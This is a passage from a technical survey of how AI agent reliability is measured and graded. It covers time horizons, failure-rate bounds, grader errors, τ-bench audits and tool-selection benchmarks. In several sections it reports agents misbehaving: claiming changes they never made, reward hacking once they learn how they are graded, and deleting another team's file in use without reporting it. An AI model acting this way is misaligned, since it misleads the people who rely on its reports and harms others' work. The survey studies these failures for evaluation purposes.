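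Most of this came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. In a second model, gpt-oss-20b, going from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the shared steps by about 31 percentage points, and the longer lists accounted for roughly half of that drop. These tests used small models solving arithmetic problems rather than agents using tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over. An effect in this direction means that measuring *p* on short tasks and raising it to a high power overestimates success on long ones.

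Errors were even more likely in the later steps. If the second half of the 48 steps had been no harder than the first, the share of runs with every step right should have been at least the square of the share with the first half right. In the first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points lower than that. When Zhao later set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value, the error rate returned to about that of a short task. This favours splitting long tasks into short ones, but only if somebody can confirm the value passed from one to the next. Zhao counted only the first error in each run, so these results can't be explained by earlier errors in the context causing later ones, an effect covered in a later section.

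### The half-life of an agent

For most real tasks nobody knows the number of steps, but METR does know how long its tasks take a human expert. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of that human time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If it is constant, success falls by half over every stretch of length *h*, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

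success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The half-life *h* is then the 50 percent time horizon, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The formula also predicts horizons that are hard to measure. The 80 percent horizon should be about 1/3 of *h*, and the 99 percent horizon about 1/69. For GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, the predicted horizons are 44 minutes at 80 percent and 2 minutes at 99 percent.

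The shape of the curve alone can't show how much agents recover from their mistakes. If an agent repairs a constant share of its errors, the recovery formula gives the same kind of curve with a longer half-life. So Ord's reading of the pattern as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering doesn't quite follow. Ord did call the evidence "merely suggestive", and offered the constant rate as a baseline from which to measure departures.

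Some measurements don't fit a constant hazard rate, which predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured horizon was 25 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, reported 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, while a constant hazard rate implies about three times. Success rates start to fall earlier than a half-life predicts and then decline more slowly. By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that an agent's hazard rate probably falls as a task goes on, which would make an agent that got through the first hour less likely to fail in the second.

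Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this either, because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and that the hazard within each task is constant. The agent then succeeds on 47 percent of one-hour tasks. A single half-life would predict 22 percent at two hours, but the agent succeeds on 44 percent, because at both lengths it fails nearly all the hard tasks and completes most of the easy ones. The combined hazard therefore falls with length even though the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao proves that the combined hazard can fall even when the hazard rises within every task.

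Repeated runs of the same task could help settle the matter, since they show how much tasks differ. In one release of METR's data, these runs suggested a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models. In a newer release, the result depended on which tasks Zhao included, and it disappeared for tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. The inference also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps done alone, and this assumption failed in the arithmetic experiments. The half-life is still useful for rough estimates, but it hasn't been established as a description of how agents fail.

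### What the latest horizon data can bear

The time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, and that difficulty rises again beyond 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

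The horizons have also become less certain as they have grown. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update, which included the working-week tasks, ends with the words "are getting harder to measure". A reanalysis later that month, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, so the trend is much more certain than any single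 horizon.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents the sharpest challenge, comparing 80 percent horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from Epoch AI's capability index. By Naam's figures, the horizons on the companies' own tasks were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam acknowledges objections, including that the index may be the wrong yardstick and that some tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, no agent can exceed 80 percent at any length. Still, it is hard to explain all of a 33-fold gap this way, and a hospital's requests are probably closer to messy office work than to METR's self-contained tasks.

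### Showing that a failure is rare

Time horizons are of little help to a clinic that wants an agent to make a serious error less than once in 1,000 runs. In an evaluation, METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which is plenty for finding where success crosses 50 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

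If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *q* ≈ 3/*n* when *q* is small, so *n* runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Twenty such runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs if none fail and about 4,700 if one fails.

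The runs also have to be independent and typical of real use. Suppose a team runs 100 test requests 30 times each, for 3,000 runs in total, and sees no failures. If failures are systematic, the team learns little more from 30 runs of a request than from one. It then has closer to 100 independent observations, which give a bound of 3 percent. Pan and colleagues also say that the affected parts need retesting after any change to the prompt, model, tool or workflow, so an unannounced model update can make much of the clinic's 3,000-run record out of date.

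A failure rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are, even when it is well supported. Suppose 99 percent of an agent's errors cost a clinic $10 each in staff time and 1 percent cost $100,000 each. The average error costs about $1,010. A team that studies 50 errors has a 60 percent chance of seeing none of the expensive ones, and would then estimate the average at $10.

Severity is heavy-tailed when very large losses become rare only slowly as their size increases. In one standard example, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Losses between $1,000 and $10,000 then add as much to the total as losses between $10 and $100, and so does each higher tenfold range, up to the largest possible loss. If large losses become rare more slowly than that, the largest few dominate the total, and the average of past errors is almost useless for predicting the next one. Clinical harm plausibly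 has a tail like this, since the same kind of slip can result in a wrong appointment or a misplaced decimal point in an opioid dose. Pan and colleagues want benchmarks to report tails and severity instead of means. A hard maximum dose in the ordering system would limit the worst case directly, whereas another thousand runs without an error would only lower the estimate of how often dosing errors happen.

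## How an agent's success is graded, and how graders err

Testing an agent over thousands of runs requires a grader to decide which runs failed, and the grader's mistakes matter more as the agent gets better. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, and the grader wrongly fails 1 percent of the good runs and misses a tenth of the bad ones. In 10,000 runs the agent fails 10 times, but the grader reports about 109 failures, of which only 9 are real. If the agent failed half the time, the same grader would report a failure rate of 45.5 percent, which is close enough for most purposes.

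### The same phone call under different graders

Suppose the woman who wants to move her cardiology visit from 9 June to an afternoon the following week also gives a new phone number. Her cardiologist has two free slots on 16 June, at 2:00 and 3:30 p.m., and clinic policy requires the agent to check her date of birth before changing anything. The test designer writes down one correct run, in which the agent checks the date of birth, searches for slots, moves the visit to 2:00 and updates the phone number.

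A grader can compare the agent's tool calls with a list of expected calls. It can instead compare the final database with the records a correct run would leave. A third method awards points for milestones, which are intermediate results such as finding a free slot. A language model can also read the trajectory and judge it. Any of these methods can pass a bad run or fail a good one.

| Grading method | A bad run that passes | A good run that fails |
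|---|---|---|
| Matching tool calls | Every call matches, but the rescheduling call times out and the visit stays on 9 June | The agent updates the phone number before moving the visit |
| Comparing the final database | The agent skips the date of birth and happens to have the right patient | The patient prefers 3:30, and the target state has 2:00 |
| Milestones, with a pass mark of three out of four | The agent does everything except move the visit | The patient asks for 2:00 herself, so the agent books it without a search, and a second milestone fails because her phone number was already up to date |
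| Model judge reading the conversation | The agent announces a change that it never made | The agent is curt, and the judge marks it down although the booking is right |

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives a similar example of the problem with grading agents by matching their tool calls. To pass the test, an agent must fetch a hotel booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and update the support ticket, in that order. An agent that reads the ticket first, or skips fetching the profile, fails even if it leaves all the records correct.

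Comparing databases avoids this problem because an agent passes if it produces the right records, whatever steps it took. But the comparison covers only what the test's author thought to include. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the checks can miss duplicates. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examined five task templates in which repeating a write action changes the data, and in two of them a run that made the change twice still passed. A hospital test with the same gap would accept two potassium orders in place of one. In the paper, counting the records caught the duplicates without failing any correct run.

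A stricter method reduces the whole database to a hash, a short string that almost certainly changes if any record does. This catches duplicate records, but it may fail an agent for wording a free-text note differently from the test's author.

Milestones have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a program still has to detect each one. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, gives partial credit for milestones. In one task, the agent must tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, wrote replies with the right totals but the budget decisions reversed, and these got full credit. Replies with a wrong total lost credit, so the program was checking the numbers but not the decisions.

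A model judge could have caught the reversed decisions, but model judges also make errors. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) graded 99 customer-service conversations both with a model judge and with a program that checked the final state. The two graders agreed on 74 percent of the conversations, but chance alone would have produced agreement of about 71 percent, since two graders that pass most runs will often agree whatever the agent did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.09. The comparison can't show which grader was wrong more often, but at least one of them was a poor measure of whether the agent had succeeded.

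Some grading errors are bugs. Xiao and Cai found that the scorer for a set of tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Fixing this raised the scores of three models by more than 80 percentage points each, with no change to their answers.

### τ-bench and its answer keys

The best-known benchmark for customer-service agents, τ-bench, grades mainly by the final state of a database. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the database, and a language model plays the customer, following private instructions. The first version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 (the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts) was below 25 percent in retail. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a run could pass and still break policy,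 for example if the agent issued a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

To find faulty tasks, they also ran each shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and reread the instructions and answers of those it never completed. This is a sensible way to find answer keys that no agent can match, but it won't find a key that accepts wrong answers.

Many errors survived, especially in the airline tasks. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of every task by hand. In one airline task, the policy allowed compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent had changed or cancelled the reservation. The customer wanted neither, yet the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In a shop task, the answer key required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the policy forbade. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that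 such errors capped scores at roughly 70 percent for the airline tasks and 92 percent for the shop tasks.

They also found vague instructions in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. One simulated customer had to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the answer key accepted only one. An agent can pass such a task on one run and fail it on another by luck, so it looks inconsistent even though the test is at fault.

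Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, clarified the instructions and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. A company choosing a model by the original scores could have picked the wrong one. Better grading accounts for only part of the improvement, because clearer instructions also make a task easier. With 50 tasks, a difference of a few points means little, but noise is unlikely to explain why one model gained 34 points and another gained 9.

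Princeton University's agent leaderboard, HAL, draws on this audit. HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems in their grading or specification. On the other 26, the best agent scores 83.1 percent, according to HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. No agent scores above 56 percent on the older leaderboard, which covers all 50 tasks. The two lists come from separate evaluations, so the faulty tasks may not explain the whole gap.

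On the older leaderboard, the people running the test had also leaked answers to one agent by accident. The agent's harness supplied worked examples, and the file of examples included tasks from the test itself. Correcting the answer keys would not have revealed the leak. The Princeton team removed the agent's results in December 2025, as Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* records.

Grading by final state also has trouble with requests that the agent should refuse. In τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, the reference solutions to 24 airline tasks don't change the database. *Veritas* (2026) points out that the grader can't distinguish an agent that handles these tasks correctly from one that does nothing. For example, a patient who asks for a refill she isn't entitled to should get an explanation, and perhaps an appointment with her doctor, but this kind of grader would pass an agent that didn't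 reply.

τ²-bench's main novelty was giving the simulated customer tools too. In its telephone-company tasks, the agent may have to talk a customer through changing a setting on their phone. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, found that success fell by up to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of operating everything themselves.

The current version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026 with a banking domain and voice calls. The banking agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25 percent of the banking tasks. Finding the rules was only part of the difficulty, since the model completed only 40 percent when it was given exactly the documents it needed.

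The voice tests, which include accents, background noise and interruptions, are the closest to a clinic's telephone line. Sierra reported that voice agents completed 26 to 38 percent of tasks under these conditions. Text agents completed about 54 percent without a reasoning step before each reply and about 85 percent with one. One misheard letter in a name or email address could stop the voice agent from identifying the caller, and every later step then failed.

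Later scores are harder to compare. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning the best agents score too close to the top for the benchmark to distinguish them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro led the four models on LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* in June 2026 with 72.9 percent. That is an overall score, so it can't be compared with the March scores for banking alone. Future AGI, which sells software for testing agents, counts more than 75 corrected tasks in τ³-bench, so scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either.

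### When the calls succeed and the records are wrong

Microsoft built ThinkingBox, a test environment for business tasks, to catch agents that confirm work they haven't done. In its example, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room away from the lifts. The agent finds the booking and tells the guest it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses ThinkingBox to test models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the same records, and a simulated user gives details only when the agent asks. Programs check the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. For 30 tasks, a model judge also answers narrow questions about the reply, such as whether the agent warned the guest that a quiet room wasn't guaranteed.

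Each model attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar success rates on single runs, at 66.5 and 65.4 percent. But Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 on only 25.3 percent. GPT-5.4 failed all 20 runs on 45 tasks. Those 45 would be the first to check for faulty answer keys, with the method Yao and colleagues used on the shop.

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by their main visible symptom. On average across 14 models, 80 percent of failures involved a tool error or a fruitless search from which the agent didn't recover, and some of these agents carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10 percent, a write action succeeded but left the records wrong, for instance because the agent had changed the wrong record or set the wrong status. A grader that checked only whether the calls ran would have passed many of these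 runs.

Individual models differed widely from the average. Such wrong updates made up 28 percent of failures for o3-pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 2 percent for Opus 5. o3-pro also failed much more often, so wrong updates occurred in about 22 percent of all its runs, compared with less than 1 percent for Opus 5. Each failed run received only one label, so the true figures could be somewhat higher. Still, the strongest models now fail more often because of what they do after a tool reports an error than because of wrong updates.

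### Agents that cheat

An agent can also exploit a weakness in the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. In one form, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls solution contamination, the agent gets information it wouldn't have in the real setting. In a booking test, for example, the agent might find the file that holds the target state.

Learning how its work will be graded can be enough to lead an agent to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions stated that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated too.

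The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A grader that measured only free space would have passed this run.

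Among the 20 models tested, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The choice of scenarios alone can't explain gaps this wide, but a low average can hide a high rate in one scenario. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8 percent. If a clinic's work resembled that one scenario, the average would greatly understate how often the agent would cheat there.

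### Process and outcome in medicine

One reason to grade an agent's process as well as its outcome is that careful and careless work can leave the same patient record. For example, an agent that orders potassium without checking kidney function leaves the same order in the chart as one that checked. If the patient's kidneys are healthy, a comparison of final records gives both agents full marks, even though skipping the check could harm a patient on dialysis. Comparing clinical records also misses privacy violations, such as an agent opening other patients' charts while looking for the right one.

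Better test cases can expose some skipped checks. If the test includes a dialysis patient who should not get the standard dose, an agent that skips the check will leave a wrong order, and an ordinary comparison of records will catch it. But the test writer has to think of each important check in advance and include a patient for whom skipping it would produce a wrong order. Whichever patients are included, comparing records won't show which charts the agent opened needlessly.

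Process grading can easily mark down good work. Suppose the agent should look up potassium, kidney function, allergies and current medicines before it files an order. It can do these four lookups in 24 sequences (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), all equally safe, but a grader that accepts only one sequence fails the other 23.

Cuadron and colleagues offer some evidence that departures from the expected lookups matter little. They measured how many more or fewer write actions and other steps each run had than a successful one. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write action cut the odds of success by 96 percent, and each extra or missing step of another kind cut them by 19 percent. For GPT-5, the figures were 87 and 4 percent. However, success meant reaching the right final state, which a lookup can't alter directly, so the study could hardly have detected any danger in skipping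 a safety check.

Much of the dispute over grading by trajectory goes away if the grader checks a few rules instead of the whole path. For example, a rule that the agent must complete all four lookups before placing the order accepts all 24 possible sequences of lookups and rejects an agent that places the order first. Microsoft argues against grading by trajectory but makes an exception for tasks that require or prohibit a specific action.

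Clinicians then have to decide which actions those are and word the rules carefully. If the doctor's message already includes this morning's kidney result, an agent that sensibly uses it will fail under a rule that requires a lookup. A rule that the agent must *know* the result before ordering is closer to what the clinic wants, but a program can't check that from the list of tool calls alone, so a person or a model judge has to read the conversation.

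## Experiments on choosing and using the right tool

Anyone who grades an agent's whole trajectory needs a list of mistakes to look for. Researchers who study tool calls use different names for these mistakes, but most fit into seven groups. The table lists them roughly in the order they can arise, with invented examples from an agent that answers a doctor's questions about potassium.

| Failure | Example |
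|---|---|
| No call when one is needed | The agent reports a potassium of 4.1 without opening the record |
| Wrong tool | It calls a tool that returns the normal range instead of the patient's result |
| Wrong argument | It requests the result from last December instead of this one |
| Skipped prerequisite | It files an order without checking whether another is already pending |
| Ignored result | The laboratory tool returns 3.1 and the agent reports 4.1 |
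| Invented result | The agent reports the 3.1 correctly and adds a kidney result that no tool returned |
| Needless call | The doctor asks why potassium matters to the heart, and the agent searches the patient's chart |

A reader who knows which tools an agent should have called can find missing calls and wrong tool choices from the log of tool calls alone. Finding ignored or invented results requires comparing the agent's answer with what the tools returned.

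### Skipped calls and guessing

If a tool returns a value that the model already remembers, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) avoids this problem by having simulated tools return values that a model would be unlikely to guess. For example, one tool gives a share price of $247.83, when a model relying on its training data would answer about $180. A model that calls the tool and still answers $180 has ignored the result.

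The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, divided equally between finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 need a tool, and 250 are control tasks that the model should answer directly, such as explaining a concept. Each field has nine tools. The model gets one chance to call a tool and then has to write its answer. A program and two model judges label each run, and the majority label is used.

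Grok-4.3 had the best result of the 19 models. It called the tool and used the result faithfully in 86.3 percent of the tasks that needed one. The average was 75.0 percent. Models skipped the call in another 19.3 percent of tasks, ignored the result in 4.8 percent and invented something in 0.9 percent. Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. These six models show the range:

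| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Invented a result | Needless calls on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
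| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The two Llama models called tools on most of the control tasks, while none of the other 17 models did so on more than 1.6 percent. Yet the Llama models also skipped about a fifth to a quarter of the calls they needed to make. A developer who tells a model to call tools more often so that it skips fewer calls could end up with unnecessary calls as well as skipped ones.

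The figure for skipped calls includes some other mistakes. Soni defines a skip as a run without a valid tool call, but both judges were also told to use the label when the model called something other than the expected tool. Wrong tools probably explain only a minority of the skips. The program counts only missing calls as skips, and the judges jointly overruled it in 8.4 percent of all judgements. Many of those changes turned a failure into a success. Refusals to answer also count as skips.

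The figure for invented results, on the other hand, is probably too low, because it covers only what a model adds after a real call. Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking made no valid calls, yet some of their answers named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. The benchmark counts these answers as skips, though a doctor would call them invented results.

Ignored results may also be more common outside the test. Soni's finance prompt tells the model in capital letters that the tool's value is the truth, even if it contradicts what the model has memorized. Few developers are likely to put it so strongly. Even with this instruction, the typical model ignored 12.2 percent of results in finance by the program's count, compared with 0.7 percent in cybersecurity. Models may have memorized share prices more strongly than security flaws. The tools in this test also return clean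 data. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed each stage of a tool call in turn and found that disturbing the tool's output did the most damage.

Soni's finance prompt also tells the model not to answer from memory, so it is odd that skipping was so common. It may be part of a general habit of guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, blames tests that reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones. Under that rule, a model with any chance *g* of being right does better by answering than by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs a point, the expected gain is

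*g* − (1 − *g*) = 2*g* − 1

which is positive only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

The firm's own test penalises wrong answers. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong, partial and missing answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm changed the questions in October, so later figures aren't comparable with these. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4 percent each.

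A model that answers more questions correctly can still often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest share of correct answers, at 79 percent, but its net score of 67 implies that about 12 percent of its answers are wrong. That is more than half of the 21 percent it fails to answer correctly. The tiny LFM3-1.7B, by contrast, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 percent.

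No one has tested whether guessing explains skipped calls. These figures come from factual questions rather than tasks with tools, and ToolFailBench did not include any of the models named here. A model that guesses less might call tools more often, or it might decline to answer, which Soni would also count as a skip. Forcing the lookup prevents skipped calls whatever their cause.

### Misleading tools planted in the catalogue

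Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, studied why models pick the wrong tool by adding misleading tools, called canaries, to a set of 12 ordinary ones. They made each canary by changing one property of an ordinary tool, so a model's choice of it points to a particular mistake. For example, when asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, which was described as having research-grade capabilities that the task didn't need, instead of `convert_units`.

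The table shows how often models called each type at least once in tasks that included it. The six hosted models run on their companies' servers, and the other two are small models that anyone can download.

| Planted tool | How it misleads | Average of six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Boasts of powers that the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
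| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that its description leaves out | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Granularity trap | Covers one special case, such as one city's weather | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Semantic decoy | Has a similar name but returns old, stored data | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated year or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Parameter trap | Requires a value that the agent can't supply | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

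Each of the eight models attempted 120 tasks three times under three conditions, for a total of 8,640 runs. A third of the runs had no planted tools. In the main condition, where each task included the types of planted tool chosen for it, the three frontier models made an average of 7.9 percent of their calls to planted tools, compared with 12.9 percent for the three mid-tier models and 33.5 percent for the two small ones.

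Models within each tier differed widely around these averages. Among the frontier models, the figure was 1.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8 percent for GPT-5.2. Two mid-tier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.4 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.1 percent), did better than two of the three frontier models, but the mid-tier GPT-4.1 (31.1 percent) did worse than one of the small models. A company's training methods may matter more than the tier, though two models per company are too few to be sure.

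Runs with a larger share of calls to planted tools tended to fail more often. The rank correlation between that share and task success was −0.34, where −1 would mean that runs with a larger share always did worse. This figure pools all eight models, so it may partly reflect that weak models call planted tools more and also fail at tasks for other reasons. Comparing each model's success rate with and without the planted tools gives more convincing evidence. Adding the tools cut GPT-5.2's success rate by about 11 percentage points and Llama's by 10, while neither Claude model showed a clear change.

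Trapped runs succeeded 52 percent of the time when the agent corrected its mistake by going on to call a correct tool, and 16 percent of the time when it did not. Opus 4.8 recovered in 82 percent of its trapped runs, though it had only 11, and Llama recovered in 18 percent.

Anand and Chattaraj changed one property at a time and also ran the same tasks without the planted tools, so they can attribute a wrong choice to a known cause, which is hard to do with an ordinary log. To check whether strong models were merely spotting suspicious phrases, they tried milder wording, and the frontier models' average barely changed, from 7.9 to 7.5 percent.

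Experiments with planted tools can't measure the error rate in an ordinary catalogue, because that also depends on how often such tools occur there. If one request in 50 involves a misleading tool, and the agent chooses it 20 percent of the time, the agent will choose a misleading tool on 0.4 percent of requests. The experiment measures only the 20 percent, and that figure changes with the rest of the list. GPT-4.1 chose the boastful tool in 57.9 percent of tasks in the main condition, but in only 28.6 percent when all six types were present.

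Some of these choices may not be mistakes. In a real catalogue, a tool described as more accurate may well be so, and the agent usually has only the description to go on. A hospital would probably benefit from keeping boasts out of its tool descriptions and removing old versions of tools.

### Large catalogues and tools that depend on one another

The planted-tool experiment used a small catalogue, whereas MCP-Bench connects agents to 28 live servers with 250 tools in total, including medical calculators, financial data and databases of research papers. Wang and colleagues wrote its 104 tasks as ordinary requests that don't name the tools. In one, a user asks why some melanoma patients become resistant to treatment and wants real paper and trial numbers in the answer. For each task, the agent also sees more than 100 tools from ten irrelevant servers.

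The 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, had little trouble formatting tool calls. GPT-4o's arguments matched the schema 98.3 percent of the time and GPT-5's 99.3 percent. The two models differed much more in how well they fulfilled the task, which a model judge scored at 0.39 out of 1 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for GPT-5. These scores are quality ratings, not shares of tasks completed.

Some tasks needed tools from one server and others from two or three. GPT-5's overall score was 0.75 on both kinds, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that strong models handle more servers well. But the judge's rating for choosing suitable tools was lower on the tasks with several servers for all 20 models, falling from 0.78 to 0.75 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those tasks were also harder in other ways, so the larger choice of tools may not be the cause. The benchmark also can't measure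 how much the irrelevant tools hurt, since every task had them.

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of irrelevant tools. Its catalogue has 315 tools, including more than 150 interdependent tools from seven simulated applications. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash performed well with the full list, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once there were more than 300 tools to choose from.

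Even the models that handled the long list well often failed at the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 16 models, completed 55 percent of the 47 tasks. Three people with long experience of agents completed 94 percent, using the same tools through typed commands. To pass, an agent had to make every required change and no others. Gemini made 86 percent of the required changes on average, so many of its failed attempts came close to passing.

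Dependencies between tools explain some of the difficulty. To send a message, for example, an agent may have to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's identifier, unblock the recipient and obtain permission. Agents also tended to assume that nothing was left over from earlier sessions. In one shopping task, the basket already contained a banana, but the agent added the new items without checking and paid for everything. An agent that files a potassium order without checking for a pending one makes the same mistake.

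Dependencies also make it risky to have an agent search for tools instead of reading the full list. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of search:

| Tools the model could see | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 55% | 42% |
| The 30 closest matches to the request | 13% | 11% |
| The 60 closest matches to the request | 28% | 25% |
| Results of its own searches during the task | 37% | 26% |

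Messaging someone and unblocking a contact aren't very similar in meaning, so a search based on similar meaning can easily miss the unblocking tool when the request is to send a message. Li and colleagues used a small, general-purpose search model, and a better one might narrow the gap. Their full list was about 30,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current context window, so a developer with a few hundred closely connected tools should try the full list before relying on search. Grouping each tool with its prerequisites, so that a search returns them together, might also help.

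GPT-5.1 completed 19 percent of the tasks. It often gave up after an error that it could have fixed. It averaged fewer than three successful tool calls per task, compared with ten for Gemini 3 Flash.

### When a dependable tool stops working

During a long session, an agent may learn that one of several similar tools works, but that tool may later stop working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent answered up to 90 requests using three groups of interchangeable, neutrally named scheduling tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the others returned only a failure message. The group that worked changed after the 15th request and could change again after the 40th and the 65th.

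At the 40th request, Ye made three copies of each session. In one copy nothing changed, in another the original group started working again, and in the third the agent had to switch to a group that had never worked before. The table shows the share of later requests that each model completed.

| Model | No change | Return to the original group | Switch to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
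| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
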